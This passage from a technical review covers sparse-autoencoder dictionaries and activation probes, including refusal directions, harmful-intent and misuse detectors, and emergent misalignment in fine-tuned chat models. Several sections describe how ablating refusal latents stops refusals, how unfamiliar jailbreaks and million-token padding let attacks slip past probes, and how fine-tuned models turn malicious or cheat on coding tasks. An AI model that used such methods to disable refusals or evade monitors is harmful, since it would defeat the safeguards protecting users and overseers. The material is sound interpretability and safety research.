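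Leaving the outliers in can also make a dictionary look much better than it is, if it was fitted on data that included them. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted dictionaries on ten base models and found that in some models these huge values put nearly all the variance along a single direction. In Qwen-2.5-7B, only about 0.11 percent of the variance lies outside that direction. Their dictionary missed 33 percent of this remainder, but that is less than 0.04 percent of the total, so the explained variance was 99.96 percent. Nearly everything that distinguishes one ordinary sentence from another would be in the remainder, which the dictionary reconstructed poorly.

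Explained variance from two studies is therefore comparable only if both treat outliers the same way, and no single simple rule suits every model. Excluding the first position of each sequence cut the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97 to 3 percent in Llama-3.1-8B but left it at 99.7 percent in Qwen-2.5-7B. Among public dictionaries, Delisle and Tan found little distortion in the two collections for Gemma 2 and Llama-3.1-8B, where the unexplained share of variance outside the dominant direction was only 2 to 5 percent larger than the reported unexplained share. In an unfiltered collection for Qwen models, the unexplained share outside that direction was typically about 99 times larger than the reported one.

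Filtering out outliers is harmless for someone who only reads the latents on ordinary words, but it is a bigger concern for anyone who splices a dictionary into a running model, because the model has to process newlines too. Tool logs contain many newlines, so the outlier counts, which come from the Pile, may not apply to them.

### Newer models and real conversations

Base dictionaries transfer well for Gemma 2, which replaced the model that failed. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* briefly tests one of the dictionaries that Lieberum and colleagues released. Replacing activations with the dictionary's reconstructions raised the loss by 0.863 in the base version of Gemma 2 2B and by 0.886 in the chat version, on the same 409,000 tokens of OpenWebText. The increase was less than 3 percent larger in the chat model. Either increase multiplies perplexity by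 about 2.4, so the dictionary is only a rough substitute for the activations in both models.

Lieberum and colleagues ran a harder test on the larger Gemma 2 9B. They took 1,024 prompts from the data Google had used to train an earlier model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, to follow instructions. The chat version of Gemma answered them, and the team spliced dictionaries into its residual stream as it processed those answers. The base dictionaries raised the loss almost as little as dictionaries fitted on the chat model did. The two sets of dictionaries differed more in explained variance, as they had for Mistral. Like Galichin and colleagues, the team suspects that chat training mostly reweights old concepts, and that the new ones it adds have less influence on the next token.

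The competing chat dictionaries were fitted on pretraining documents wrapped in the chat template, so the small gap shows only that the change of model worsens reconstruction only slightly on rollouts. The comparison doesn't measure how much better a dictionary fitted on real conversations would have done. Lieberum and colleagues propose fine-tuning on chat data and testing on conversations with several turns.

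He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, fitted dictionaries on all 32 layers of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, using a public mixture of web pages, books and code. They then applied 64 of them to the chat version as it processed about 4,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of chatbot logs, so both the model and the text differed from those used for fitting. They saw no significant deterioration except at the last layer. At layer 15, one dictionary raised the loss by 0.162 in the base model and 0.090 in the chat model.

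He and colleagues attribute that drop to the conversations, on which predictions are more robust to small errors in the activations, so it doesn't mean that the dictionary fits the chat model better. The experiment didn't include a dictionary fitted on the chat model or run the same text through both models, so it can't distinguish a good dictionary from an easy test. It is still useful evidence that the dictionary doesn't fail badly on ordinary conversations, at least on average.

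Transfer also holds in Dream-7B, a diffusion language model. Such models start with a sequence of masked positions and fill them in over several steps, instead of writing from left to right. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DLM-Scope*, fitted dictionaries with the same settings on the base and chat versions of Dream-7B at six depths. They spliced both sets into the chat version and measured its loss on masked tokens, first on held-out text and then on answers to instructions.

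At the first five depths, from layer 1 to layer 23, the two sets of dictionaries gave almost identical results. At layer 27, the deepest, the base dictionary raised the loss more than the chat dictionary did, especially on the answers. Wang and colleagues conclude that the base dictionary lacks directions that the chat model uses there to follow instructions. The test covered only brief answers, 30 tokens long.

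The last layer was the exception in both Llama and Dream, which generate text in different ways. A plausible reason is that chat training acts on the output, and the last layer is closest to it. The July 2024 tests and those on the mathematics and Python models each used a single layer well before the last, where transfer seems to be easiest, so their results are weak evidence about how well a dictionary transfers at the last layer.

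### One dictionary throughout reinforcement learning

Chat training is often followed by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (September 2026) used a single dictionary to follow a model through this stage. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, on mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers in a required format. They saved 13 versions of the model over 600 training steps, including the starting one.

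When two dictionaries are fitted separately, the numbering of their latents is arbitrary, so latent 500 in one has no relation to latent 500 in the other. Du and colleagues avoid this problem by fitting one dictionary of 12,288 latents on activations pooled from all the saved versions of the model. They then freeze it and compare how strongly each latent responds before and after training. Because the pool includes the later versions, this does not test whether a dictionary fitted before reinforcement learning still works afterward.

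About ten latents accounted for most of the change. Those that grew stronger responded to paragraph breaks, arithmetic operators and the symbols that surround formulas. Adding the directions of such latents to the starting model raised the share of answers that were correct and properly formatted from 5.0 to 19.2 percent, about the same as the 17.5 percent after reinforcement learning. When the graders ignored formatting, accuracy was 27.5 percent at the start, 33.3 percent with the added directions and 30.8 percent after training. These differences are within the margin of error. In this short run, the model mainly learned to format its answers as required.

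These conclusions assume that the dictionary fits every version equally well. The team checked this by measuring the unexplained share of the variance, which rose only from 52.1 to 53.9 percent. This rules out a collapse in fit but little else. More than half the variance is unexplained throughout, so a large change could occur in the part that the dictionary never captures. The dictionary also activates exactly 32 latents on every token by design, so a worse fit can't show up as a rise in active latents.

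A further weakness is that Du and colleagues fitted the dictionary on activations at the last token of each prompt, before the model has written anything, and made their main measurements of change there too. But they interpret the latents and steer with them to explain and change the text that follows. A splice-in test on the generated solutions would show more directly whether the dictionary fits where they use it.

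Their results agree with the pattern in Llama and Dream. They fitted dictionaries at five depths, and the largest change in any latent's average strength was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27, the last. Reinforcement learning, like chat training, seems to alter the end of the model most.

### Inputs longer than the training sequences

Researchers fit most dictionaries on sequences of about a thousand tokens or fewer, and reconstruction error tends to grow with position even within that length. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports that later tokens are harder to reconstruct and suggests that the residual stream there contains more concepts at once, which is plausible because the model has more earlier text to track. The pattern depends on which activations the dictionary describes. In the Gemma 2 9B dictionaries, Lieberum and colleagues found that error for attention-layer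 outputs is nearly flat after 100 tokens. For the layers that process each token separately, error peaks at around the tenth token and then declines slightly.

He et al. provide one of the few measurements on sequences longer than the dictionaries' training length, which was 1,024 tokens. They took 166 documents from L-Eval, a benchmark for long inputs, cut each to 8,192 tokens, and ran the base model on them. Over the last 1,024 tokens, the average reconstruction error was 12 percent higher than on the training data, and the number of active latents had risen from 50 to 55 per token. The error had roughly levelled off by then.

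This is fairly encouraging for documents eight times the training length. Part of the 12 percent rise in error may come from differences between L-Eval's text and the training mixture rather than from length. However, the long-input results cover only error and active latents. Splicing in the dictionary at position 8,000 could still harm predictions more than that rise suggests, as happens with the outlier tokens.

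He et al. expect that a little fine-tuning on long text would remove most of the extra error, but they had not tried it. Their long inputs were documents given to a base model, with no conversation, tool output or model-generated text. A coding agent 200,000 tokens into a session has an input 24 times as long as the longest they tested.

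## Whether text-trained dictionaries contain the concepts behind chat behaviour

A dictionary can pass all these reconstruction tests and still have no latent for the concept a researcher wants to find. By the frequency argument, a dictionary fitted on web text could lack a latent for refusal, and researchers can use the refusal direction to check.

### Rebuilding the refusal direction

The team that ran the July 2024 splice-in tests did this check on Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, the smallest of their models. They trained two dictionaries on the same middle layer, one using the Pile and the other using LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations. Both dictionaries had 32,768 latents and were trained on 400 million tokens with identical settings. The team also wrapped each Pile document in Qwen's chat template, as if a user had pasted it in, so that both dictionaries' training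 data included the template's markers.

Each dictionary did better on its own kind of text, by a moderate margin:

| Dictionary fitted on | Explained variance on conversations | Explained variance on the Pile | Rise in loss on conversations | Rise in loss on the Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 81.2% | 74.2% | 0.390 | 0.616 |
| The Pile | 75.4% | 80.8% | 0.502 | 0.280 |

The gap was far larger for refusal. For each latent, the team subtracted its average strength at the end of harmless requests from its average at the end of harmful ones. They picked the *k* latents with the largest differences and found the weighted sum of their directions closest to the refusal direction. A single latent from the conversation dictionary came closer than 32 latents from the Pile dictionary.

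The top latents in the conversation dictionary are also easier to interpret. Two of them are active on the template markers at the end of harmful requests, one of them often when the request is sexual. A third is active at the end of harmless requests. The top latent in the Pile dictionary is also active on template markers, but often after the assistant's answer, and the second is active on newlines, often in text about chemistry. The Pile latent most similar to the refusal direction seems to represent mentions of harm in general, and is active on words like "bomb" and "terrorists". The team's explanation is that the Pile contains plenty of writing about harm but few harmful requests, so a dictionary of this size has a latent for harm in general but none for harmful requests.

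The team then removed one latent's direction at a time from the model as it responded to 100 harmful requests. Removing the best conversation latent was slightly more effective at stopping refusals than removing the refusal direction, and removing the best Pile latent was less effective than either. The team counted refusals and read some of the answers, but did not measure how harmful the answers were or whether the model had lost other abilities.

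To separate the effect of the text from the effect of the model, they fitted two more dictionaries on Qwen's base version, again one on conversations and one on the Pile. The base-model dictionary fitted on conversations reproduced the chat model's refusal direction better than the chat-model dictionary fitted on the Pile, and its closest single latent was also closer to that direction. The choice of text therefore mattered more than the choice of model for capturing the refusal direction.

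These results all come from one very small model and one SAE design, with a single dictionary for each combination of model and text. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of training data and found that dictionaries that reconstruct about equally well can still contain different latents. Dictionaries trained on far less data often reconstructed nearly as well as one trained on 500 million tokens. But for one design on Gemma 2 2B, only 2 percent of latents had a strict match in the 500-million-token dictionary after 5 million tokens of training, and 29 percent after 50 million. A second Pile dictionary for Qwen might therefore happen to contain a better refusal latent, although chance is unlikely to make up a difference of more than 32 to one.

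In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) fitted dictionaries on larger chat models, versions of Qwen3 with up to 8 billion parameters, and could steer the models toward refusing with selected latents. This result doesn't show whether text-trained dictionaries for the same models would lack such latents.

There is some theoretical reason to expect the same pattern elsewhere. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that the latents of an optimal dictionary must satisfy, such as that no latent is active only when some other latent is active. Real dictionaries meet these conditions on their training data, but increasingly fail them as the test data becomes less similar to it.

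### Detecting harmful intent under new jailbreaks

Reconstructing a known direction has little practical use in itself. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested dictionaries on a task that a chat service might need, detecting users who want help with something harmful. They used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, mostly at layer 20. They counted a prompt as harmful if the user's intent was harmful, even when a jailbreak had made the model comply.

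The team expected dictionaries to do well here. A *dense* probe puts a weight on every entry of the activation, so it can pick up any accidental difference between the harmful and harmless examples. A *sparse* probe uses only a few latents. If those latents correspond to real concepts such as danger or violence, the probe should be less likely to pick up accidental differences and hold up better on unfamiliar prompts.

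The team trained the probes on 4,046 prompts, with harmful ones from HarmBench, a public safety benchmark, and harmless ones from Alpaca. They added one of four jailbreaks to some of the harmful prompts, including role-play scenarios and a string of characters from an automated attack. They also made harmless prompts that look harmful, for example by asking the model to count the words in a dangerous request. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, including harmless questions that models often refuse by mistake. It included two jailbreaks that were absent from the training data and two new ways of making harmless requests look harmful, such as asking the model to repeat a dangerous text in capitals. When jailbreaks varied in strength, the team used the weaker ones for training.

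The dense probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the new jailbreaks and sources. No single latent could fit the training set. Sparse probes with about 20 latents fitted it and did nearly perfectly on fresh prompts of the same kind. On the new jailbreaks and sources, however, they were clearly worse than the dense probe, although the team had predicted they would be better.

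The sparse probes might have failed because they used the wrong latents or because the dictionary had lost some of the information. To find out which, the team trained dense probes on the dictionary's full reconstructions, which draw on every latent. Compared with dense probes on the real activations, this lowered the AUROC by only about 0.002 on held-out familiar prompts, but by 0.048 on the new prompts. There, the probes misordered about one in a thousand pairs of harmful and harmless prompts with the real activations, and about one in twenty with the reconstructions. The reconstructions were therefore missing some of the information the dense probe relied on for unfamiliar prompts, and choosing better latents could not restore it.

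Smith and colleagues suspected the training text. Their first dictionaries were the chat-model ones from Lieberum and colleagues, which had seen no rollouts. So they tried several ways of adding conversations:

- training a new dictionary from scratch on chat data alone;
- fine-tuning the existing dictionaries on chat data, starting from either the base-model or the chat-model version;
- starting the fine-tuning before the original training had ended, to keep the total number of steps the same;
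- resetting some of the latents at random before fine-tuning, in case all of them were "already taken";
- adding the probe's own training prompts to the fine-tuning text.

Training the dictionary on conversations closed about half the gap to the dense probe, and the choice of training method made little difference as long as the text included rollouts in some form. The team recommends the method that needs the least compute, which is to fine-tune a dictionary on a little chat data after fitting it on pretraining text. A dense probe on the fine-tuned dictionary's reconstructions still lost 0.039 of AUROC on the new prompts, compared with 0.048 before fine-tuning.

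The last item on the list is some evidence against the frequency argument, which holds that a dictionary lacks a latent for harmful intent because its training text contains too few harmful requests. Adding thousands of them, some repeated, made no significant difference. However, the results varied a good deal between training runs, so the experiment could have missed a small improvement.

The team offers several explanations and guesses that more than one is right. Harmful intent may depend on too many concepts for a few latents to express, even in a perfect dictionary. This dictionary may have learned the relevant concepts badly or left some of them out. It may also represent accidental patterns as cleanly as meaningful ones, in which case a probe limited to a few latents could still rely on the accidental ones. In an early version of the experiment, only the harmless prompts contained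 questions, so a latent that responded to question marks was among the most predictive. The team found this by reading the latents and then removed the difference from the data. Because that fix presumably helped the dense probe too, the comparison slightly understates the usefulness of dictionaries.

After these results and similar ones from other groups, Smith and colleagues made fundamental SAE research a lower priority. They still recommend dictionaries for exploring puzzling behaviour and finding flaws in datasets.

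### Latents that are narrower than their labels

Sparse probes also do worse on tasks unrelated to harm. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared probes on latents with ordinary probes across 113 classification tasks, mainly on Gemma 2 9B. With plenty of balanced training data, the team chose whichever method did best in validation, and adding latent-based probes to the standard options slightly lowered the chosen method's accuracy. For eight tasks, the team also changed the test prompts, for example by translating them or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Ordinary logistic regression generally performed better than the latent-based probes on the changed prompts.

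In one of the eight tasks, the probe has to detect the phrase "living room". One latent in the dictionary is described as responding to mentions of living rooms, and that latent alone has an AUROC of 0.99 on English prompts but 0.64 on French translations. The team translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the latent was strongest in English and completely inactive in French. Chat training can't explain this, because only the text had changed. Someone who had labelled the latent from English examples would have had no reason to expect it to fail in French.

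Accidental patterns explain only a little of the drop. Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were, and discarded the least relevant. On two tasks, this raised the AUROC on the changed prompts by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than it had fallen. The drop happened mostly because relevant latents stopped responding.

A concept can also be present in a dictionary and go unnoticed. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* searched the chat-model dictionaries for Gemma 2 for latents that show whether a passage contains the answer to a question. On the dataset used for the search, the best latents reached about 80 percent accuracy and a dense probe about 90 percent. On other datasets, both were inconsistent. The probe, for instance, did well on equations with a missing variable, as did several latents, but did badly on questions about whether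 the model knows a celebrity's age.

The dictionary did contain good latents for the celebrity questions and the other datasets, but the original search did not rank them highest. Combining more of the top latents improved accuracy on the original dataset, but on the others it did no better than the best single latent. So a report that a dictionary has no latent for some concept may only mean that the search used the wrong examples.

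### OpenAI's persona latents

However, a dictionary fitted entirely on a base model and pretraining text has explained a behaviour in chat models called *emergent misalignment*. When developers fine-tune a chat model on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong advice about car maintenance, it may start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. After training on the car advice, GPT-4o responded to a request for ways to make money quickly by suggesting a bank robbery.

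Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause of the misalignment with a dictionary of 2.1 million latents, trained on 136 billion tokens of pretraining documents. They ran chat versions of GPT-4o on 44 test questions before and after the bad fine-tuning, and ranked the latents by how much their average activation increased. They then steered the model with each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten that affected misalignment most.

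The "toxic persona" latent was the most effective. In pretraining documents, it is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. In conversations, it responds to jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers in the style of a comic villain, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. Several of the other nine latents relate to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues propose that the model learned to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice.

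This latent also works as a detector of misalignment, since the change in its strength separated every misaligned model in the main experiments from every aligned one. Its strength rose noticeably when only 5 percent of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the model's misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment became visible only with at least 25 percent bad data for health advice and 75 percent for code. The latent was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems, even though that model scored zero on the main misalignment test.

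Wang and colleagues point out that this was a fairly easy case. They already knew what misbehaviour to look for, they had questions that brought it out, and the fine-tuning was brief, so the model's representations had probably changed little. They also tested part of the method without the 44 questions, ranking latents by their change on the fine-tuning data alone. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents still ranked in the top 100. But the toxic persona latent was not very active in models fine-tuned on human-written data, even though some of these models gave a mix of malicious and incoherent answers. The team thinks a different mechanism is at work in these models.

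The comparison is also between two versions of a chat model, so it can't show whether a text-trained dictionary covers what chat training changed. Another group tested this with Gemma 2 2B. They ranked the latents in a base-model dictionary by how much more active each was in the chat model, and found nothing they could interpret. They thought the dictionary might have been too small or the two models too different. They also had not filtered the latents by steering, as Wang and colleagues did.

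### The case that chat training reuses old concepts

Galichin and colleagues studied six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They fitted dictionaries of 65,536 latents on the base models, using 2 billion tokens of web-style text, and tested them at three depths. Switching to conversations increased unexplained variance by about 5 percent, and switching to the chat model added another 2 to 3 percent. Dictionaries fitted on chat models and conversations did about 9 percent better than the transferred ones, despite having a quarter of the training tokens.

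One might explain the small losses by saying that a chat model's activations are nearly the same as the base model's. To test that, the team ran both models on the same web text and kept only the tokens where the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, which were 13 to 17 percent of the total in a typical model. For each one they computed

explained ratio = (dictionary's squared error on the chat activation)/(squared distance between the chat and base activations)

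Galichin and colleagues divided the dictionary's squared error in reconstructing the chat activation by the squared distance between the chat and base activations. A ratio below 1 means that the reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is. The ratio ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models and depths. They also divided the number of latents active in both models by the number active in either, and got between 0.1 and 0.5. If each model had 100 active latents, a ratio of 0.33 would mean that they shared 50. The dictionary therefore gives a fairly good description of what chat training changed, but uses a different set of latents than for the base model. The researchers call this *feature drift*, meaning that old concepts become active in new situations.

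They also used refusal as their test case, in Gemma 2 2B. They chose the text-trained latents whose strength differed most between harmful and harmless requests, and looked for the combination closest to the refusal direction. The best single latent had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with that direction. Eight latents together reached 0.30, and 64 reached 0.51. In Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space, 64 random directions would reach about √(64/2304), or 0.17, so the latents capture part of the refusal direction. But a similarity of 0.51 still leaves 74 percent of the direction's squared length unaccounted for.

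Even so, removing the rough copy from the chat model's activations cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100 percent to about 10 percent, as low as with the true refusal direction. Adding it made the model refuse about half of harmless requests. The team then built a second combination from 64 latents chosen using the base model's activations on the same requests. Only 5 of these latents were in the earlier set. Removing the second combination left about 70 percent of responses safe, and adding it made the model refuse less than 5 percent of harmless requests. This makes it unlikely that removing just any loosely related direction would have had the same effect as removing the rough copy.

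Galichin and colleagues conclude that refusal consists largely of existing concepts that chat training put to a new use. The evidence fits that conclusion but doesn't rule out that chat training also added new concepts, which could account for some of the missing 74 percent. They acknowledge that drift doesn't fully describe what fine-tuning does, and they tested only refusal by intervention.

### What crosscoders find in chat models

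Crosscoders are a more direct way to look for new concepts. A *crosscoder* is a single dictionary fitted on two models, here a base model and its chat version. On each token, a latent has one strength that applies to both models, but a separate direction for each. If a latent's base-model direction shrinks to zero length, the base model apparently does not use that latent. Researchers took such "chat-only" latents to be concepts that chat training had introduced.

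Many of these turned out to be artefacts. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) traced them to the usual sparsity penalty, which multiplies each latent's strength by the combined length of its two directions. If a concept exists in both models with strength 1 and directions of length 1, a single shared latent has a penalty of 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent have penalties of 1 × (0 + 1) and 1 × (1 + 0), which also total 2. Because the penalty is the same either way, training may split one concept into two latents that each look specific to one model. The penalty can also push a latent's base-model direction to zero when the concept is present but weaker in the base model.

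To check for such cases, the team measures how well a supposedly chat-only latent helps to reconstruct the base model's activations. They find the scaling factor that makes the latent's contribution best fit the base activations, do the same for the chat activations, and divide the first factor by the second. The ratio is near 0 for a concept specific to the chat model and near 1 for a shared one. In Gemma 2 2B, the standard crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents, and most failed a version of this test. The team then replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, a rule that keeps only the most active latents in each batch of training data. Most of the remaining chat-only latents passed the same test.

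Many of these latents are easy to interpret. One activates when the user states something false. Another activates on personal questions, at 57 for "When were you scared?" and 16 for "When are people scared?" Several relate to refusal, each with its own triggers. A latent for stereotypes reaches 48 on a remark about disliking French people but stays at zero on a question about building a bomb, while a different latent activates on requests for harmful instructions. Others track requests for summaries, missing information or the length of answer the user wants.

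About 40 percent of the chat-only latents are active mainly on template markers. To test how much the chat model's behaviour depends on those markers, the team fed base-model activations into its later layers but kept the real chat activations at the markers. This brought the output as close to the chat model's normal predictions as adding the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 top-ranked latents did, or slightly closer. Refusal information is also concentrated at these markers. The best Qwen latents are active on the markers after a request, and Smith and colleagues could detect harmful intent about equally well from the marker that ends the user's turn as from the whole prompt. Even if a dictionary is fitted on web pages wrapped in the template, its training data seldom includes these markers after a harmful request.

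Even with all its latents, the corrected crosscoder removed 78 percent of the difference in predictions between the hybrid and the real chat model near the start of an answer, but only 59 percent over whole answers. Over whole answers, the part of the activations that it failed to reconstruct was slightly more informative than the part it reconstructed. Members of the team later fitted an ordinary SAE on the difference between the chat and base activations, and recovered 88 percent.

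Minder and colleagues say that their crosscoder method also can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that has become active in new places. This is because each latent has a single strength shared by both models. Suppose the base model has a concept for danger that is active on the word "bomb", and chat training makes it active on the marker after the request as well. On that marker, the concept's strength should be high for the chat model and zero for the base model. One shared strength can't be both, so the crosscoder may use a separate chat-only latent. Galichin and colleagues would call this change drift, but in the crosscoder it would look like a new concept.

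### Whether the results conflict

The two refusal experiments reach different conclusions, but in both, a text-trained dictionary spreads refusal over many latents. In Qwen, 32 text-trained latents were further from the refusal direction than one latent fitted on conversations. In Gemma, the best text-trained latent had a similarity of 0.10 to the refusal direction, and a combination of 64 reached 0.51. This is a failure for the Qwen team, who wanted a few latents that a person could read, but a success for Galichin and colleagues, because the combined direction controls the model.

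The claims that chat training adds few concepts and that text-trained dictionaries lack chat concepts can also both be true, since the first is about the model and the second is about the dictionary. The Qwen base model is the best evidence for this. It had no chat training, yet a dictionary fitted on its activations over conversations had a latent close to the chat model's refusal direction. The base model apparently represented something very like "this is a harmful request" already, and the Pile dictionary missed it for lack of examples. (Qwen may be a favourable case, if this base model saw as much conversation in pretraining as the later Qwen2.5 models apparently did.)

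The DeepMind and OpenAI teams drew opposite lessons about the value of dictionaries, but they were working on different tasks. Smith and colleagues had thousands of labelled prompts for a property they had chosen in advance. With such labels, a dense probe is more reliable and takes less compute. Wang and colleagues didn't know which internal change they were looking for, so they had no labels to train a probe on. They used the dictionary to get a list of candidates and confirmed the important ones by steering. A dictionary can help researchers work out what to look for even if it is a poor detector under attack.

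It is unclear why the villain had a latent in a text-trained dictionary when refusal did not. Frequency is an obvious explanation, because fiction and news reports are full of immoral characters, whereas few web pages contain a harmful request to an assistant. But the OpenAI dictionary was also 64 times as large as the Qwen one and was trained on 340 times as much text, which might have been enough for it to include refusal as well. Looking for the refusal direction in a very large text-trained dictionary would help to distinguish between these explanations. On Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks, probes did about equally well with dictionaries of 16,000 and a million latents, which suggests that size alone may not be enough, although those tasks did not include refusal.

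## Tests of misuse probes on long prompts, multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks

Smith and colleagues' dense probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on unfamiliar jailbreaks. Kramár and colleagues got a much worse result on long inputs. They fixed each probe's threshold on short prompts and then ran it on inputs of up to a million tokens. Their simplest probe missed 14 percent of short attacks and 99 percent of long ones. They used the same model for both, so the difference comes from the data.

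### The test on Gemini 2.5 Flash

The probes read activations halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's chat models, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to detect because many harmless ones look similar. For example, someone who asks a model to find the weaknesses in a piece of code may be planning to fix them. The probes are applied to the user's input but not to the model's answer.

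The final test covers nine kinds of input. The team used only some of them to train the probes, and only two to set the thresholds:

| Kind of input | Used in training | Used to set the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | yes | yes |
| Short attacks | yes | yes |
| Harmless short security questions | yes | no |
| Harmless security conversations | yes | no |
| Multi-turn attacks | yes | no |
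| Ordinary long prompts | no | no |
| Long attacks | no | no |
| Known jailbreaks | no | no |
| Automated red teaming | no | no |

No prompt appears in more than one stage. The training set is small, with 3,175 prompts, only 41 of them multi-turn attacks. Even the ordinary short prompts differ between stages. The training stage uses prompts from one Google product, while the threshold is set on non-coding prompts from another and the final test uses coding prompts from that second product.

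The team made the long prompts by surrounding a short request with public code repositories. The harmless prompts average more than 900,000 tokens. In the harmful prompts, the request comes at the beginning, at the end or just before the last repository. These prompts are reasonably similar to what a user might send when pasting in a codebase, but they lack the tool calls and error logs of an agent's session.

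Each threshold minimises a weighted average of error rates, in which the false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts has ten times the weight of the miss rate on attacks. This weighting makes sense for a service where attacks are rare, but the miss rates below depend on this choice about how many false alarms to accept.

### Combining the scores of a million tokens

The probes give every token a score and differ mainly in how they combine those scores. The simplest is the mean linear probe, which averages them. The other designs first pass each activation through a small neural network. An attention probe also learns to give each token a positive weight, *a*, so that it can concentrate on the tokens that matter. For a prompt of *n* tokens with scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, it computes

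attention = (*a*₁*s*₁ + *a*₂*s*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*s*ₙ)/(*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*ₙ)

The weight is exp(*q*·*y*), where *y* is the network's output for that token and *q* is a learned vector. A *MultiMax* probe drops the weights and takes the highest score:

MultiMax = the largest of *s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ

The *rolling-window* probe is a compromise. It applies the attention formula to tokens 1 to 10, then to tokens 2 to 11, and so on to the end of the prompt, and keeps the largest result. (In practice these probes have ten or twenty "heads", each with its own learned vectors, and add up the heads' results.)

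To see why length matters, suppose a harmful token scores 5, any other token scores −1, and the mean probe flags prompts whose mean score is above 0. A prompt with 200 harmful tokens and 100 others has a mean score of (200 × 5 − 100 × 1)/300 = 3, so the probe flags it. If the same 200 tokens are in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the mean is (200 × 5 − 899,800 × 1)/900,000 = −0.9987, so the probe misses the attack and scores the prompt almost the same as an entirely harmless one, which scores −1.

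Attention helps only to a limited extent. If the probe gives each harmful token 20 times the weight of any other token, harmful tokens get 98 percent of the total weight in the short prompt but only 0.4 percent in the long one, so the long prompt scores −0.97. To flag it, the probe would need to give each harmful token about 900 times the weight, and training on short prompts does little to produce such a large ratio.

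The maximum is still 5 however long the prompt is, but a long prompt contains far more harmless tokens that could score highly by accident. If each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of doing so, the chance of at least one accidental high score is 0.03 percent in a prompt of 300 tokens and about 59 percent (1 − 0.999999^900,000) in a prompt of 900,000. The rolling window reduces this risk by averaging a stray high score with its neighbours, though the attention weights can still give the stray score more weight.

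Another remedy comes from Anthropic. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, had already found that mean probes do worse on long inputs. They kept the mean probe's training but changed how it scores a prompt, using a moving average:

new average = 0.5 × (score of this token) + 0.5 × (old average)

The prompt's score is the highest value the average reaches. The latest four tokens always carry about 94 percent of the weight, so this probe behaves much like a maximum over very short passages.

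### Results on long prompts

These are the error rates that Kramár and colleagues report for short and long inputs:

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean linear probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
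| Rolling-window probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Moving-average probe | 11.4% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 13.5% |
| MultiMax probe, 10 heads | 15.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 7.8% |
| MultiMax probe, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The probes look fairly similar on short inputs. On long ones, the two that average over the whole prompt miss nearly every attack, as the dilution argument predicts. They also raise almost no false alarms. The attention probe flagged none of the 812 harmless long prompts, so an operator who checked only for false alarms on these would think it was perfect.

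The maximum-based probes instead raise too many false alarms on long prompts. The 20-head version caught every long attack but also flagged 82 percent of ordinary long prompts, which would make it useless on a coding product. Its false alarm rate on ordinary short prompts was 1.1 percent, about the same as the mean probe's, so tests on short prompts alone would not have revealed the problem.

The rolling-window probe avoids both failures, and the team chose it for further experiments. Training an attention probe on long inputs works about as well, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations for a million tokens don't fit in the processors' memory, and the software has to keep moving them in and out. The miss rates for long attacks are consistent with a test set of roughly 230 prompts, so 3.0 and 1.3 percent would be about seven and three missed attacks.

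This is good evidence that a better way of combining scores can replace expensive training data, at least when the only change is that a recognisable request is surrounded by a lot of code. The team needed long test prompts to find this out. They also compared the designs on nine public classification tasks, using a Gemma base model and test examples similar to the training examples. The attention probe had the highest median AUROC on these tasks, 0.98, by a tiny margin. Someone choosing a design from those results could have picked the attention probe, even though it misses 88 percent of long attacks.

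Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on the data used for setting thresholds. Another version often did much better on the final test. They suggest that a better mix of validation data might have helped them identify it.

### Conversations that turn harmful

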